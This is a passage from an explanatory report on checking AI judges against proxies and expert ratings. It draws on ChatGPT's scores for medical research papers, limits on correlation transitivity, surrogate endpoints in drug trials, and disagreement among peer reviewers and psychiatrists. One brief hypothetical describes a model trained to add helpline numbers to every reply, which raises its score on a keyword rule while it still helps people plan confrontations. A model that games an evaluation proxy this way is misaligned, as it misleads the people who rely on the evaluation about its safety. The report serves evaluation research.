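| trial | 9.5% | 24.3% |
| conclusion | 10.8% | 30.2% |
| was | 36.6% | 67.0% |

Some of the words concern subject matter. Genetics, cell biology and the search for mechanisms were associated with high scores, and studies of patients with low ones. Other words concern style. Phrases such as "here we show that" were common in the higher-scoring half, while past tenses and section headings were common in the lower-scoring half.

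Differences in how abstracts are written overlap with differences in the research, because a clinical trial report usually has a heading for its conclusions and a genetics paper often doesn't. Word counts can't separate the two. Separating them would require rewriting abstracts while keeping the research the same, as later tests of judges do.

The articles with the lowest scores were mostly studies of patients with negative results. The lowest-scoring article reported an early trial that combined the cancer drug sorafenib with radiotherapy. Patients had serious side effects, and the paper concluded that the combination did not merit further study. Though disappointing, this result may spare other patients the same harm.

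Two examples from the famous journals are similar. A trial in *NEJM* found that the drug serelaxin did not reduce deaths from cardiovascular causes in people with acute heart failure. In one run, ChatGPT gave it 2*, calling the trial well executed but lacking in "novel insights". A trial in *The Lancet* found that giving stroke patients three anti-clotting drugs instead of the usual one or two did not prevent more strokes and caused more major bleeding. It concluded that doctors should not routinely use the combination. In one report, ChatGPT gave it 3*.

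An *eLife* paper on how a ring of proteins contracts during cell division got 4*. Its abstract begins one sentence with "Strikingly" and says that the work "unprecedentedly reveals" a role for the ring's curvature. "Strikingly" had not appeared in *The Lancet* since 2013. (The study's appendix prints a ChatGPT report beside this abstract that praises possible uses in pest control, so it probably belongs to another paper.)

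ChatGPT gives patient studies low scores, and Van Eck and colleagues found that clinical research also tends to attract fewer citations than basic research. In much of medicine, then, ChatGPT and citations perhaps undervalue the same papers. They disagree on papers in the most famous general journals, which publish large trials that other researchers cite heavily.

### Two explanations and a failed remedy

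Thelwall and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores. One is that ChatGPT responds to how strongly an abstract states its claims. *NEJM* abstracts end with a plain statement of the result, and *Lancet* abstracts end with a short, careful interpretation. *eLife* abstracts sometimes say outright that a finding is new or important. ChatGPT had only the abstract, whereas a panel member can find the importance of a trial in the body of the paper, and medical papers are short enough that many panel members may read them in full.

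The other explanation is that ChatGPT undervalues research that directly affects people's health. A medical author doesn't need to explain that preventing strokes is good, so the abstract may not mention it. Originality may also matter less in clinical research than ChatGPT assumes. Repeating a trial in a different population can be valuable because it follows an established design, and an expert would be unlikely to mark it down for that.

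The panel may also have been too generous to these journals. Its members could see where a paper had appeared, while ChatGPT received no journal name. Panels had to ignore journal impact factors, but the reputation of a journal like *The Lancet* may still have influenced them. Without the scores for individual papers, nobody can check whether the panel rated Leicester's *NEJM* and *Lancet* articles highly or whether the department's high average came from other work.

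As a remedy, the researchers told ChatGPT to be a "draconian academic expert", allowed half points, and added the sentence "Research that directly affects human health is particularly valuable." Then they scored all 9,872 articles again. The average score fell from 3.55 to 3.47, still well above the REF average of 3.27. The correlation with the departmental means also fell, from 0.134 to 0.117.

This is weak evidence against the idea that ChatGPT only needed a reminder about human health, because the new prompt changed three things at once. The harsher tone may have offset a benefit from the added sentence. The researchers had also chosen the wording using just 20 articles, looking mainly for lower scores. They advise judging articles in these prestigious journals by other means, or at least allowing for the bias.

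### Newer models and other expert scores

*In which fields do ChatGPT scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) extended the comparison to 107,212 articles across all 34 fields. ChatGPT 4o's scores correlated positively with the departmental means in 33 fields, including Clinical Medicine, which had previously been the exception. In 21 fields, the scores followed the means more closely than long-term citation rates did. Google's models seem to behave similarly. *Is Google Gemini better than ChatGPT at evaluating research quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash did only slightly worse than ChatGPT 4o-mini on samples from the same 34 fields.

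GPT-5 mini does better still. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) reports that the model's average scores for departments follow the REF averages more closely than citations do in 31 of the 34 fields, with correlations as high as 0.905. That figure is for whole departments in the best field, so it is not comparable with the 0.134 for single papers in Clinical Medicine. The totals also don't show how much the newer model has improved in medicine, or whether it still gives low scores to trials in *The Lancet*.

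All of these results depend on departmental means. To avoid relying on those alone, Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026) used two sets of reference scores in *Can small and reasoning large language models score journal articles*, which covered 2,780 papers in six health and life science fields, including Clinical Medicine. One set was the usual departmental means. For the other, Thelwall scored every paper himself on a nine-point scale using the REF criteria.

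Departmental means come from experts but don't show the quality of individual papers. Thelwall scored individual papers, but he is not an expert in any of the six fields, though he has published in four. A non-specialist may also judge quality by some of the same visible signs as a model.

In both sets, medium-sized models that anyone can download did about as well as ChatGPT 4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and models trained to reason step by step had no clear advantage. Averaging five scores beat using a single score in all 16 comparisons. Many language models therefore seem to have a rough ability to rank medical papers. But these tests measured agreement across mixed samples, so they don't show that the models treat clinical trials fairly.

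The results are weaker when scores are compared with biomedical experts' ratings of individual papers. Thelwall and Mohammadi cite an earlier test of three models on 15,000 biomedical articles that found a kappa of only 0.059, barely better than chance. Kappa is a strict measure here, because a judge that rates nearly everything one level too high will get a low kappa even if it ranks the papers sensibly.

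*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measured ranking. It used ratings from H1 Connect, a website where invited biomedical experts recommend papers and rate them "Good", "Very Good" or "Exceptional". The researchers took 5,000 papers with each rating and tested how well several models could predict the ratings of 3,000 of these 15,000 papers from their abstracts. Guessing at random would be right about a third of the time. GPT-5, the best model without further training, was right 41% of the time after seeing six examples, and its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.289. GPT-4o-mini, after training on 12,000 rated papers, reached only 46% and 0.357.

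GPT-5's ratings followed citations more closely, with a correlation of up to 0.45. Among the leading REF journals, by contrast, ChatGPT's scores agreed with the expert measure and not with citations. It would be a mistake to generalize the journal result to biomedical research as a whole.

The H1 Connect ratings are a demanding test because an expert had already recommended every paper, so the models had to separate good papers from very good ones. They are also a flawed test because each paper had only one expert's rating, so some of the disagreement between the models and the expert probably comes from that expert's own taste.

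The models did better at a coarser task. Wu and colleagues mixed papers that at least three experts had recommended with papers from the same journal issues that nobody had recommended. Without further training, GPT-5 sorted up to 72% of them correctly, and GPT-4o-mini reached 84% after training. However, some of the papers without recommendations may be good ones that the site's experts never read.

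### A second problem in Clinical Medicine

The REF also scores each department's research environment. Departments describe their strategy, staff, income, facilities and collaborations in a written statement, and panels score it for vitality and sustainability. Each department's score is public, so researchers can compare it with ChatGPT's score for the statement, without the dilution that affects articles.

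Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, did this for 1,872 statements. ChatGPT 4o-mini's scores had a Spearman correlation above 0.6 with the panels' in 27 of the 34 fields. In Clinical Medicine it was 0.301, too low to distinguish from zero with 31 departments. The only other field without a significant result was Classics, which had just 17. The researchers tried again in Clinical Medicine with the newer ChatGPT 5.1 and got 0.306. (The Pearson correlation for 4o-mini was somewhat better, at 0.419, and did pass the usual test of significance.)

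The cause seems to be different from the problem with articles. ChatGPT gave the top score to 23 of the 31 departments, while the panel gave it to 4. Because most departments tied at the top, ChatGPT's scores did little to rank them. Clinical Medicine had the highest research income of any field, £9.9 billion, and most of its statements probably look impressive when read one at a time. ChatGPT scored each statement separately, so it couldn't compare a department with its rivals as panel members could.

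ChatGPT has had trouble scoring two kinds of document in Clinical Medicine. When scoring articles, it seems to undervalue a particular kind of good research, and a prompt that stressed human health did not fix this. It also fails to distinguish excellent environment statements from very good ones, even with a newer model.

### Could the models have seen the results?

The REF results may have been in ChatGPT's training data, since each department's results are on a public website, along with lists of the papers it submitted. In principle, a model could link a paper's title to a university and adjust the score to match the department's results. Thelwall and Yaghi acknowledged that this could, in theory, account for all their positive correlations. In many fields the correlations were implausibly close to the estimated ceiling, and in three they exceeded it, though by amounts small enough to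 be due to chance.

They still thought this unlikely, because ChatGPT would have had to link several separate sources from a title and abstract alone, and none of its reports mentioned a university's reputation. An earlier small test had found similar agreement with scores that had never been public. Thelwall's own scores for the 2,780 papers give some further reassurance, since he assigned them privately. The risk is probably greater for environment statements, which make the university easy to identify. King's College London, for example, advertised that its clinical medicine environment had received 100% 4*. Wu and colleagues raise the same concern about H1 Connect, because OpenAI does not disclose what GPT-5 was trained on.

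ChatGPT's errors in Clinical Medicine suggest that it did not rely heavily on the public results. It ranked Leicester sixth from the bottom, although Leicester was the top department for its articles in those results.

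## Can a judge agree with experts yet fail against a proxy that also agrees with them?

Yes. It can happen whenever the judge and the proxy are each right about a different part of what the experts care about. Suppose a clinician gives each reply to the man with the radiator one point for referring him to help and one point for not endorsing his delusion. The keyword rule detects only the referral, and a judge notices only how the reply treats the delusion. Four possible replies would get these scores:

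| Reply | Clinician | Keyword rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral, endorses the delusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No referral, doesn't endorse it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Referral, endorses the delusion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Referral, doesn't endorse it | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The rule and the judge each correlate with the clinician at 0.71, but their correlation with each other is 0. If each of the two middle replies occurs twice, making six replies in all, they each still correlate with the clinician at 0.58, but their correlation with each other falls to −0.33. A team that checked this judge only against the keyword rule would discard it, even though it correlates with the clinician as well as the rule does.

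The same pattern can occur in real data. A column for Good Morning America gives an example from New York Yankees batting records. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to hit more home runs, but players who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs. This is probably because triples depend on speed and home runs on power.

### How far apart can they be?

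We can picture a set of scores for *n* replies, such as the clinician's, as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space whose coordinates are each score minus the set's average. The correlation between two sets of scores is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

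If the experts' arrow points from the centre of a globe to the North Pole, ChatGPT's correlation of 0.495 with the REF measure puts its arrow about 60° from the pole. The correlation of 0.288 between citations and the REF measure puts the citations' arrow about 73° from the pole. These correlations allow any angle between the ChatGPT and citations arrows from about 13°, if they point to the same line of longitude, to nearly 134°, if they point to opposite sides of the globe.

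Turning the angles back into correlations gives a general limit. If two sets of scores correlate with a third at *r*₁ and *r*₂, their correlation with each other, *r*₃, must lie in this range:

*r*₁*r*₂ − √[(1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)] ≤ *r*₃ ≤ *r*₁*r*₂ + √[(1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)]

The essay *When is correlation transitive?* proves this and shows that the limits can't be tightened, because some data reach each end.

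For the 100 leading medical journals, *r*₁*r*₂ is about 0.14 and the square root is about 0.83, so the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and citations could have been anywhere from −0.69 to 0.97. The actual correlation, −0.148, is well inside this range, so it is not paradoxical.

A team that has only a proxy can run the same calculation in reverse. Suppose we knew that ChatGPT's scores correlated with citations at −0.148 and that citations correlated with the REF measure at 0.288, but had no REF figure for ChatGPT. Its correlation with the REF measure could then be anywhere from about −0.99 to 0.90, so the citation check would have ruled out little besides an almost perfect judge.

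These limits apply only when all three correlations are measured on the same items. A team that takes the proxy's agreement with experts from an older study of different items can't rely on this range. ChatGPT's scores correlated positively with citations in a broad sample of medical articles from Scopus but showed no clear link across the journals in the REF sample, so a correlation can change a great deal with the sample.

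### When a proxy check guarantees something

Let *r*₁ be the judge's correlation with the proxy and *r*₂ the proxy's correlation with the experts. A positive link between the judge and the experts is certain only when the lower end of the range is above zero:

*r*₁*r*₂ > √[(1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)]

If both correlations are positive, we can square both sides:

*r*₁²*r*₂² > 1 − *r*₁² − *r*₂² + *r*₁²*r*₂²

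The term *r*₁²*r*₂² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

*r*₁² + *r*₂² > 1

Two correlations of 0.7 just fail this test, because their squares add up to 0.98. The judge's correlation with the experts could then be as low as −0.02. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* gives a simulated example close to this limit, in which two variables correlate with a third at 0.68 and 0.70 but with each other at −0.05.

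A barely positive correlation would be of little use. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, extended the question by asking how strong two correlations must be to guarantee that the third reaches a chosen level. The table below uses the same limits to show how closely a judge would have to follow a proxy.

| Proxy's correlation with experts | Judge–proxy correlation that guarantees a positive link with experts | Judge–proxy correlation that guarantees at least 0.5 with experts |
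|---|---|---|
| 0.288 | above 0.96 | impossible |
| 0.57 | above 0.82 | 0.997 |
| 0.70 | above 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | above 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | above 0.31 | 0.75 |

The first three rows apply to citations. The journal figure is 0.288, 0.57 was the highest correlation for single papers in any field in the 2021 REF, and 0.7 was the figure for Clinical Medicine in the previous REF. Even at 0.7, a judge would have to follow citations almost perfectly before we could be sure that it agreed moderately well with the panel. A proxy that correlates with experts at 0.9 or more would support a stronger conclusion, but we can only know that a proxy is that good if someone has already collected expert labels.

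### Errors that pull in opposite directions

Where *r*₃ falls within its range depends on how the errors of the judge and the proxy are related. The partial correlation measures this. It is the correlation that remains between two sets of scores after removing what a third set predicts about each, assuming straight-line relationships. For ChatGPT's scores and citations, with the REF measure held fixed, it is:

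partial correlation = (*r*₃ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √[(1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)] = (−0.148 − 0.143) / 0.832 ≈ −0.35

Among journals with the same REF measure, those with higher citation rates tended to get lower scores from ChatGPT. *NEJM* and *The Lancet* are examples. If we treat the REF measure as correct, ChatGPT and citations err in opposite directions.

On the globe, the partial correlation is the cosine of the difference in longitude. John D. Cook's *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) gives the formula behind this, the law of cosines for a sphere. ChatGPT's scores and citations are about 110° of longitude apart. In the example with the clinician, the rule and the judge are 180° apart, because when the clinician gives two replies the same score, the judge gives a lower score to the one the rule ranks higher.

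The −0.35 is firmer evidence than the −0.148. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated by the standard method, is about −0.51 to −0.16, which excludes zero. But the REF measure is only a rough guide to quality. If its errors are random, the true relationship is probably more negative than −0.35, because quality differences that the REF measure misses would move ChatGPT's scores and citations in the same direction. If the panel instead overrated papers in famous journals, some of the error is the panel's.

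### Agreement on yes/no labels

Many safety judges give a yes or no. Suppose the proxy matches the experts on a share *a* of the items, and the judge matches the proxy on a share *b*. With only two possible labels, the judge matches the experts when it agrees with a correct proxy label or disagrees with a wrong one.

Write *x* for the share of items on which the proxy is right and the judge agrees with it. The share on which the proxy is wrong and the judge disagrees with it is then 1 − *a* − *b* + *x*. Adding the two shares gives:

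judge's agreement with experts = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*x*

The share *x* is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least the larger of *a* + *b* − 1 and zero. The judge's agreement with the experts must therefore lie between |*a* + *b* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

If the proxy matches the experts on 90% of the items and the judge matches the proxy on 90%, the judge matches the experts on somewhere between 80% and 100%. If those figures are 77% and 80%, the range is 57% to 97%.

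Even in the first range, which looks reassuring, a judge can fail completely when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose experts call 10 of 100 outputs harmful, and a crude keyword rule passes all 100, so it matches the experts on 90. One judge flags exactly the 10 harmful outputs. Another flags 10 acceptable outputs and passes all the harmful ones. Both judges match the rule on 90 outputs, so the proxy check can't tell them apart. But the first agrees with the experts on all 100 outputs, while the second agrees with them on 80 despite missing every harmful one.

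### A judge that copies the proxy's mistakes

A proxy can also make a judge look better than it is. If a judge exactly copied the proxy that matches the experts on 77% of items, it would score 100% in the proxy check and 77% against the experts. A team choosing by the proxy check would prefer it to a judge that matched the experts exactly, because that judge would score only 77% in the check.

Once a judge agrees with this proxy on more than 77% of items, closer agreement lowers the limit on how often it can match the experts. A judge that matches the proxy on 95% of items can match the experts on at most 82%, because it must repeat most of the proxy's mistakes.

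A judge and a proxy are likely to make the same mistakes when both respond to the same visible feature. If a judge gives too much credit for a helpline number, checking it against a rule that looks for helpline numbers will count this weakness in its favor. Length can cause the same problem. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) note in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that judges often reward longer and more elaborate answers whatever their quality, and people's quick preferences may lean the same way. Agreement between the two would then partly reflect a shared bias.

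### When the labels are noisy or averaged

A judge can seem worse than it is if the expert labels are noisy or are averages. The departmental means are an extreme case. ChatGPT's correlation with them in Clinical Medicine was 0.134, and Thelwall and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 0.226 for that correlation. Dividing the first figure by the second gave an estimated correlation of 0.59 with the panel's own scores.

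This division assumes that the partial correlation in the formula for *r*₃ is zero. The square-root term then disappears and *r*₃ = *r*₁*r*₂, so 0.134 = *r*₁ × 0.226. The assumption holds if ChatGPT's scores and the departmental means are linked only through the papers' REF scores, so that among papers with the same REF score, ChatGPT's scores don't tend to be higher or lower for those from stronger departments.

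The estimate of 0.59 depends almost entirely on the assumption. Without it, 0.134 and 0.226 would allow any correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the panel's from about −0.94 to almost 1. Even a partial correlation of 0.05 in favour of stronger departments would reduce the estimate to about 0.40, and one of 0.05 in favour of weaker departments would raise it to about 0.74. The results for Leicester and Warwick suggest that biases of this size are quite possible.

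Random errors in measurement weaken correlations in a similar way. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through an example with a customer-support chatbot. A company has a record of past changes to the chatbot. For each one it knows how much a judge's average score changed and how many more customers had their problem solved. The true squared correlation between these two effects is 0.6. But only 80% of the measured variation in the judge's figures is real, and only 50% of the variation in the customers' figures. The company should therefore expect to see:

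0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A strong correlation of 0.77 would look like a moderate one of 0.49. If the company knows how large the random errors are, it can correct for them. One of Schultzberg's simulations used 200 past changes and errors as large as the real differences. The true squared correlation was 0.5, and the average estimate was about 0.13 before the correction and 0.53 after it.

The correction works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, they can raise the observed correlation above the true one, so a low correlation is not always an underestimate.

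### What medicine learned about surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have argued about proxies for decades. The outcome that matters to patients, such as survival, may take years and thousands of participants to measure. Drug trials therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size.

The classic account is by the statistician Ross Prentice. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: testing whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. To make this checkable, he set two main criteria:

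1. The surrogate must help to predict the true outcome.
2. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome.

The second criterion can be written as:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Prentice's own version of the criterion uses rates over time, such as the death rate at each point in a trial. If blood pressure is the surrogate and heart disease is the outcome, the criterion requires two patients with the same blood pressure history to have the same risk of heart disease, whichever drug they took. A drug that lowers blood pressure but also damages the heart would violate it.

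A correlation can support the first criterion, but the second is much harder to meet. Prentice gives the example of breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to use diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out pose very little risk, but narrow enough that women diagnosed with advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition helps with one requirement but makes the other harder to meet. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea.

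The standard warning about proxies is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats have a much higher risk of dying from heart problems. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed these irregular heartbeats, and US regulators approved them for severe cases. Eventually, more than 200,000 people a year took them in the United States.

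CAST tested whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers enrolled heart attack survivors whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress, and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. They stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial early. According to the final count in Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on these two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

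CAST follows the same pattern as the examples above. Patients on the drugs had fewer irregular heartbeats, and patients with fewer irregular heartbeats tended to live longer, but patients on the drugs died more often. A safety team could make a similar mistake with the keyword rule. If replies with a helpline number are usually safer, the team might train a model to add a number to every reply. The model's score on the rule would rise to 100%, even if it kept helping people plan confrontations with their neighbours.

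### A correlate is not enough

CAST is one of many cases that Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, collected in 1996. Their summary was that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail:

- The surrogate goes along with the disease but is not part of the process that harms patients.
- The disease harms patients in several ways, and the treatment affects only the one that the surrogate reflects.
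- The treatment works in a way that the surrogate doesn't register.
- The treatment has other effects, unrelated to the disease process.

They think the last of these is usually the most plausible explanation. In one trial, for example, sodium fluoride increased the density of women's spinal bones by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The trial's researchers concluded that the new bone was brittle.

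For HIV, the usual surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 16 trials. The treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death in eight of them, and CD4 counts showed a significant benefit in seven of those eight. But the counts also showed a significant benefit in six of the other eight. Scored as a judge would be, CD4 counts detected treatments that work with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 25%.

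Researchers who rely on a surrogate can also reject something good, which is closer to what happened with ChatGPT and citations. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get dangerous infections because certain immune cells can't kill the microbes they swallow. Researchers expected the drug interferon gamma to restore this ability and planned a short trial that would measure only that. They later extended the trial to count serious infections. The drug reduced the rate of these infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill bacteria, so the short trial would have missed the benefit.

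The second criterion also has limits. Molenberghs (2002) points out that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify and match his definition exactly only when both endpoints are yes/no. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that even stricter criteria can allow a treatment to harm patients while improving a surrogate that benefits them.

### Valid for which treatments?

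Prentice argues that whether a measure is a good surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. He writes that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Evidence from one set of treatments may extend to related ones. For example, a definition of advanced breast cancer that works for a standard screening programme might also work for variations on that programme.

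Regulators follow a similar rule. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) requires a clear explanation of why the surrogate should work, and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists surrogates that the US drug regulator has accepted, but warns that the agency will decide each new case separately, based partly on the disease, the patients and how the drug works.

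Schultzberg applies the same idea to language models. The "treatment" is a change to a system, such as a new prompt, and the question is whether changes that raise a judge's average score also improve outcomes for users. A judge's agreement with people on single outputs doesn't establish this. A team needs a record of many past changes of the same kind, with the effects on the judge's score and on users measured for each. Mixing different kinds of change can be misleading. In a constructed example, two groups of changes produced a squared correlation of 0.81 when combined, even though the two effects were unrelated within each group.

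Schultzberg also tested the method on 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The squared correlation between changes in these ratings and changes in clicks was only 0.023 after correction for noise, so the ratings barely predicted which headlines would attract readers. This is a weak test of judges in general, since a clear headline may give readers less reason to click, but it does show that a precise measurement can be nearly useless as a proxy for something else.

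A judge whose error rates differ between two systems can get the direction of a change wrong. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the true share of good outputs rises from 63% in the old version of a system to 65% in the new one. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good outputs but only 87% of the new version's, and it correctly rejects 95% of the bad outputs from both. The measured share of good outputs therefore falls by a quarter of a percentage point. Scoring more outputs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

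Landesberg and Narayan tested whether a correction to a judge's scores carries over from one system to another. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and five versions of a chatbot. They used one version's answers to learn a correction that converts a cheap judge's scores into those of GPT-5, a stronger reference model. The correction carried over to the similar versions they tested, but not to one designed to be unhelpful, whose corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average. GPT-5 stood in for experts, so the result concerns agreement between models. It still fits the medical rule, because the correction failed on the version that differed most from the one used to learn it.

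### The case for proxies

Proxies are usually better than the lower limit on *r*₃ suggests, because *r*₃ reaches that limit only when the judge's errors and the proxy's errors are perfectly opposed. If the errors are unrelated, the partial correlation is zero and *r*₃ equals *r*₁*r*₂. For example, if a judge correlates with a proxy at 0.7 and the proxy correlates with experts at 0.7, the judge would correlate with the experts at 0.49, well above the guaranteed minimum of −0.02.

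*When is correlation transitive?* proves that the product is also the average result if we choose the arrows at random, subject only to the two known correlations. So without other information, we should expect a judge that agrees with a good proxy to agree with experts too. But the expected correlation weakens quickly, since two correlations of 0.5 give only 0.25.

Yes/no labels behave similarly. If the judge's disagreements with the proxy are unrelated to the proxy's mistakes, the judge matches the experts on a share *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the items. That is 82% for 0.9 and 0.9, and about 66% for 0.77 and 0.8. Both figures are closer to the bottom of their ranges than to the top, so a chain of agreements may be weaker evidence than it looks.

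A comment on the same essay points out that correlation tends to carry over when two things share a cause, but not when they are separate causes of a third. If a judge and a proxy both measure the same quality imperfectly, their agreement is good evidence that each is measuring it. In the clinician example, the rule and the judge measure separate qualities that the clinician adds together, so whether they agree is weak evidence about either one. Citations and ChatGPT's scores seem to mix the two cases, since both probably reflect quality to some extent but respond to different features of a paper.

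Fleming and DeMets also see a role for surrogates in small, early trials, where they can show whether a drug has any biological effect and deserves a larger test. A team could similarly use a proxy to decide which judges to test against experts first, though the interferon trial is a reason not to discard the judges that fail against the proxy.

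## How reliable is the expert judgement itself?

So far, this report has measured the errors of judges and proxies against expert scores. But scientists often disagree about the same medical paper, and psychiatrists often disagree about the same chatbot reply. This supports the serious objection that, if experts barely agree with each other, a judge's agreement with them proves little and a cheap, consistent proxy might do just as well.

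### Two readers of the same paper

The Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research, tested its own experts on new papers, published in 2005, from research it had supported (Allen, Jones and colleagues, 2009, *Looking for Landmarks*). Sixteen senior scientists were paired by field, and each read papers and independently put them in one of four categories, from "for the record" (1) to "landmark" (4). 716 papers received two scores.

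The two scores were identical or one category apart for 96% of the papers, but random scores that used each category as often as the readers did would have reached about 88%, because the readers put most papers in the two lowest categories. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.132.

Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013), in *The Assessment of Science*, reanalysed these scores. Two assessors gave a paper the same score 47% of the time, against 40% expected by chance, and their scores correlated at 0.36. If each score is the paper's merit plus an independent error, then:

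correlation between two assessors = variance in merit / (variance in merit + variance in error)

A correlation of 0.36 means that the variance in error is about 1.8 times the variance in merit, so most of the variation in one assessor's scores across papers is error.

The assessors could also see which journal had published each paper. Their scores correlated more strongly with the journal's impact factor (0.48) than with each other's scores. With the impact factor held constant, the correlation between assessors fell to 0.15, which would mean that error added more than five times as much variance to the scores as merit did. This is a worst-case estimate because it assumes that leading journals don't publish better papers.

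Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki argue that much of the journal effect is bias. In a second dataset, from a website where experts recommend papers, they looked only at papers with 90 to 110 citations. Experts were about ten times as likely to rate a paper "exceptional" if its journal had an impact factor above 20 as if it had one below 10. But some of the journal effect is probably deserved, because citations are, by their own estimate, a noisy measure of merit. Among papers with similar citation counts, the leading journals may have picked the better ones.

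They concluded that the impact factor is a poor measure but might be the best available. In *Expert Failure*, Eisen, MacCallum and Neylon (2013) replied that merit probably has no single objective measure. If they are right, some of the "error" in the formula comes from two assessors valuing different things.

Allen and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same scores, warning that relying on citations alone would have missed papers with important results. The readers' combined ratings correlated at 0.45 with citations three years later, but there were large exceptions. A paper on how a human protein kills parasites got top marks from both readers but only 27 citations, while a paper on a cell enzyme got 3 points out of 8 and 174 citations.

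Low agreement is normal in peer review. *Designing next-generation platforms for evaluating scientific output* cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies and 19,443 manuscripts that found an intraclass correlation of 0.34 between reviewers. This means that about 34% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the manuscripts, and the rest came from differences between reviewers and random error.

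### Reviewers and citations in Italy

Italy's research assessment agency ran two larger experiments, on 9,199 and 7,667 articles. Two panel members each chose an anonymous reviewer, and the two reviewers scored the article separately. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, 2020) recalculated the agreement from the raw data. In medicine, the weighted kappa between the two reviewers was 0.22 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. Across all fields, it was 0.27 and 0.24.

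The agency had argued that scores based on citations and journal indicators agreed with reviewers better than reviewers agreed with each other. For medicine, the first experiment seems to support this, with a kappa of 0.34 between the scores and the reviewers' verdict and 0.24 between reviewers. But the comparison favours citations. The agency left out articles whose citations and journal indicators conflicted, and counting these as disagreements lowers the 0.34 to 0.23. The agency also compared the scores with a final verdict based on both reviews, which was probably less noisy than either review alone. The reviewers could also see the citation figures.

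*Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) made a fairer comparison, using 4,560 articles from the second experiment. Two of the three researchers work for the agency. They tested how closely citations and a second reviewer each predicted the first reviewer's score. On a scale from 3 to 30, both were typically off by about 3 points. For a single article, citations were about as good a guide to one reviewer's opinion as another reviewer was. This is the best support for the objection in the biomedical and scientific evidence.

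### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Experts who score AI outputs can disagree just as much. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, and sent them to four chatbots. Three certified psychiatrists rated the 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy and correctness. They first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and practising together, and they did not know which model wrote each reply.

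The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, all poor by a common guideline that sets the cutoff at 0.40. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall correlation only from 0.27 to 0.53. The psychiatrists differed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a rating was on average 0.60 points from the middle of the group, and least on replies about ADHD, where the average distance was 0.46 points.

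The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist and found three different outlooks:

- Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly passed replies that could not.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure.
- Psychiatrist C looked for attention to culture and context, and was the strictest overall.

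The experts disagreed most about "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply conveys the limits of what a chatbot can do. C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A gave a high score if a reply suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

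Random slips can't produce a pattern like that. For the other factors the evidence is less clear, because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. (The paper also describes the harm scales in two opposite ways, which makes it hard to tell whether C saw the most harm or the least.)

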